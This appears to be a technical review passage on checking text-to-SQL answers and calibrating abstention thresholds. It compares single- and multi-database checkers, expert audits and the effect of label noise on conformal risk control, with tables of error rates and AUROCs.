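The usual checker runs each query on the single database that comes with the benchmark and accepts it if its result matches that of a reference query. This can miss mistakes. For example, a query for customers over 30 and one for customers aged 30 or over return the same list if no customer is exactly 30. A stricter checker also runs both queries on 24 to 59 additional databases with the same structure and accepts the query only if the results match on every database. In a pilot test, 688 pairs of reference queries for different questions returned the same result on the single database, but only 3 pairs did so on every database.

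The databases determine both the correctness labels and the groups used to compute the confidence score. Liu and colleagues replaced the single database with many for the labels, for the grouping, or for both. They ran four SQL models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on 508 questions, using three random seeds each, and preregistered the main analysis. The table shows the joint rate on held-out questions.

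| Model | Single database, by its own labels | Same system, by the stricter test | Many databases for labels and grouping, by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

Across both analyses, the second of which used different databases for calibration and testing, the stricter test gave a risk 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher than the system's own labels did. The stricter test also rejects everything that the single database rejects, so it could not have given a lower risk, and only the size of the gap is informative.

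Using many databases for both purposes brought the risk back to about 10 percent, mainly because the system declined more questions. It returned the same query 97.1 percent of the time. Changing only the labels helped less. To keep the risk at or below 5 percent by the stricter test, a system with the old grouping had to decline every question. With the new grouping, it could answer 56 to 63 percent of the questions with three of the models.

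### What the stricter test rejects

These results don't settle the matter if the stricter test rejects some correct answers, so Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6-sol, examine all the rejected answers. The reviewer labelled each case in two separate passes, and a third pass resolved disagreements.

| Label assigned by AI | Rejected only by the stricter test (521 answers) | All rejected answers (2,779) |
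|---|---|---|
| The query answers the question wrongly | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| The question is unclear on the disputed point | 37.4% | 26.0% |
| The reference query is probably wrong | 20.5% | 31.9% |
| The difference appears only on unrealistic data | 15.9% | 5.8% |
| The results contain the same information | 0% | 1.3% |

Some of the faulty reference queries are easy to recognize. One question asks for the phone number of Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and finds nothing. Another asks which car saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns the wrong car. In both cases the model's query was better, but the checker marked it wrong.

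Human experts tested only one of the labels in the table, the one for a faulty reference query, and the others come from the AI alone. Two database engineers examined 153 reference queries without seeing the AI's labels. They judged 54.8 percent of the references the AI had flagged to be defective, compared with 20.0 percent of those it had examined but not flagged. When the results are weighted to represent all 508 questions, about 17.5 percent have a defective reference. The engineers work in the same laboratory as the researchers, and their instructions included examples of defects that the AI had found, which may have influenced them.

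When Liu and colleagues counted only the AI-labelled semantic errors as wrong, the risk was 3.4 to 5.0 points lower than the single-database system reported, so the system seemed too cautious. But this audit could only lower the risk, because nobody had checked the accepted answers for mistakes.

### What experts found on both sides

Two other SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B, including those the stricter test had accepted. They had to run each query, and they did not see the reference queries, the confidence scores or the checkers' verdicts. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9 percent of cases. The table gives the risk of the single-database system, which had a target of 10 percent.

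| Checker | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Of the answers that the stricter test accepted, the experts judged 17.7 percent of XiYan's and 15.1 percent of Kwai's to be wrong. Of the answers it rejected, they judged only 36.8 percent of XiYan's and 36.3 percent of Kwai's to be wrong. The stricter test therefore understates the risk for one model and overstates it for the other. These risk figures come from one seed and an analysis that was not preregistered. The gap between the experts' figure and the system's own varied with the method of handling unclear questions, but stayed between 6 and 12 points.

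The experts' verdicts also allow a calculation of the stricter test's error rates for each model.

| | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the test rejects | 21 of 93 (23%) | 41 of 94 (44%) |
| Right answers that the test rejects | 36 of 371 (10%) | 72 of 371 (19%) |

The questions and the checker are the same for both models, but both of the checker's error rates are about twice as high on Kwai's answers. An operator who measured these rates on XiYan's answers and used them to correct Kwai's results would get a risk of 113 percent. Using Kwai's rates to correct XiYan's results would give −29 percent. The experts found that almost the same share of each model's answers in the table was wrong, about 20 percent.

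### A score judged by the test that built it

Researchers usually assess a confidence score by its AUROC for predicting correct answers. Many text-to-SQL systems use the same database to group queries when computing the score and to label them when assessing it. If a wrong query differs from a correct one only on a case missing from that database, the software puts both in one group, which raises the confidence, and then marks both as correct.

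Liu and colleagues built four scores of this kind, once with the single database and once with many, and assessed each version with both sets of labels. In all 16 combinations of the four scores and four models, each version looked better when judged by the test used to build it. The combinations are not independent, since they use the same questions and the four scores use the same groups. But two scores based only on token probabilities did not show this pattern, so the pattern does not arise just because one set of labels is harder to predict.

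The table shows AUROCs for the share of the largest group. The expert figures cover one seed and only the questions on which the experts agreed.

| Model and databases used for grouping | Single-database labels | Many-database labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B, single | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.627 |
| Kwai-32B, many | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.697 |
| XiYan-32B, single | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.560 |
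| XiYan-32B, many | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.575 |

By expert labels, grouping with many databases improved Kwai's AUROC by 7.0 points, close to the 9.2-point gain under the stricter test on the same questions. XiYan gained 8.3 points under the stricter test but only 1.5 by expert labels, which could be due to chance. The low AUROCs by expert labels are a bigger problem than the disputed gains, because XiYan's 0.56 is barely better than guessing, and a threshold on its score can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

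The tests of ProbGuard have a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues measured its calibration against verdicts from CalibEval, which had also supplied ProbGuard's training targets. The reported calibration error of 2.5 points therefore measures how well ProbGuard predicts CalibEval's verdicts. At a true risk of 1 percent, CalibEval's mistakes add 5.7 points. The jailbreak results are better evidence because GPT-5 judged those answers.

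### Calibrating on noisy labels

Random mistakes in the calibration labels usually make a conformal threshold stricter. If 5 percent of answers are wrong and 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the apparent error rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 percent, so the system declines more questions than necessary. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10 percent of their calibration labels, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 8.5 percent, and the error rate never exceeded the 10 percent limit. With that many flips, even a perfect set of answers would have an apparent error rate of 10 percent, equal to the limit. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a system that compares pairs of answers, with up to 20 percent of labels flipped.

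A checker whose mistakes are mostly missed errors makes the risk look lower than it is, whereas random label flips have the opposite effect. If the checker catches half of the wrong answers and never flags a right one, a true risk of 20 percent looks like 10 percent, and the threshold is too loose. The expert audit found a gap of about this size for XiYan-32B. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels, apart from a few cases of adversarial noise, but the XiYan-32B gap arose without an adversary.

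Some conformal methods correct for label noise, but only if the kind of noise is known. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) relies on assumptions about how the labels were corrupted. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses a known noise level to find the threshold that clean labels would have given, and assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on the input. The SQL checkers violate this assumption, because whether a wrong query passes depends on the query and on the data in the databases.

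Estimating the noise level requires correct labels for both good and bad answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits a judge that decides whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. For one catalog, labellers found only three nonexistent titles in the sample, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the labellers.

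If people have to label a sample anyway, an operator can use their labels to calibrate the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set an uncertainty threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the judge's error rate below a chosen limit on the cases it decides. When the judge's uncertainty is above the threshold, it searches the web, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it leaves the case for a person. The experiments exclude those cases, but an operator who wants the violation rate over all answers would still need people to label them.
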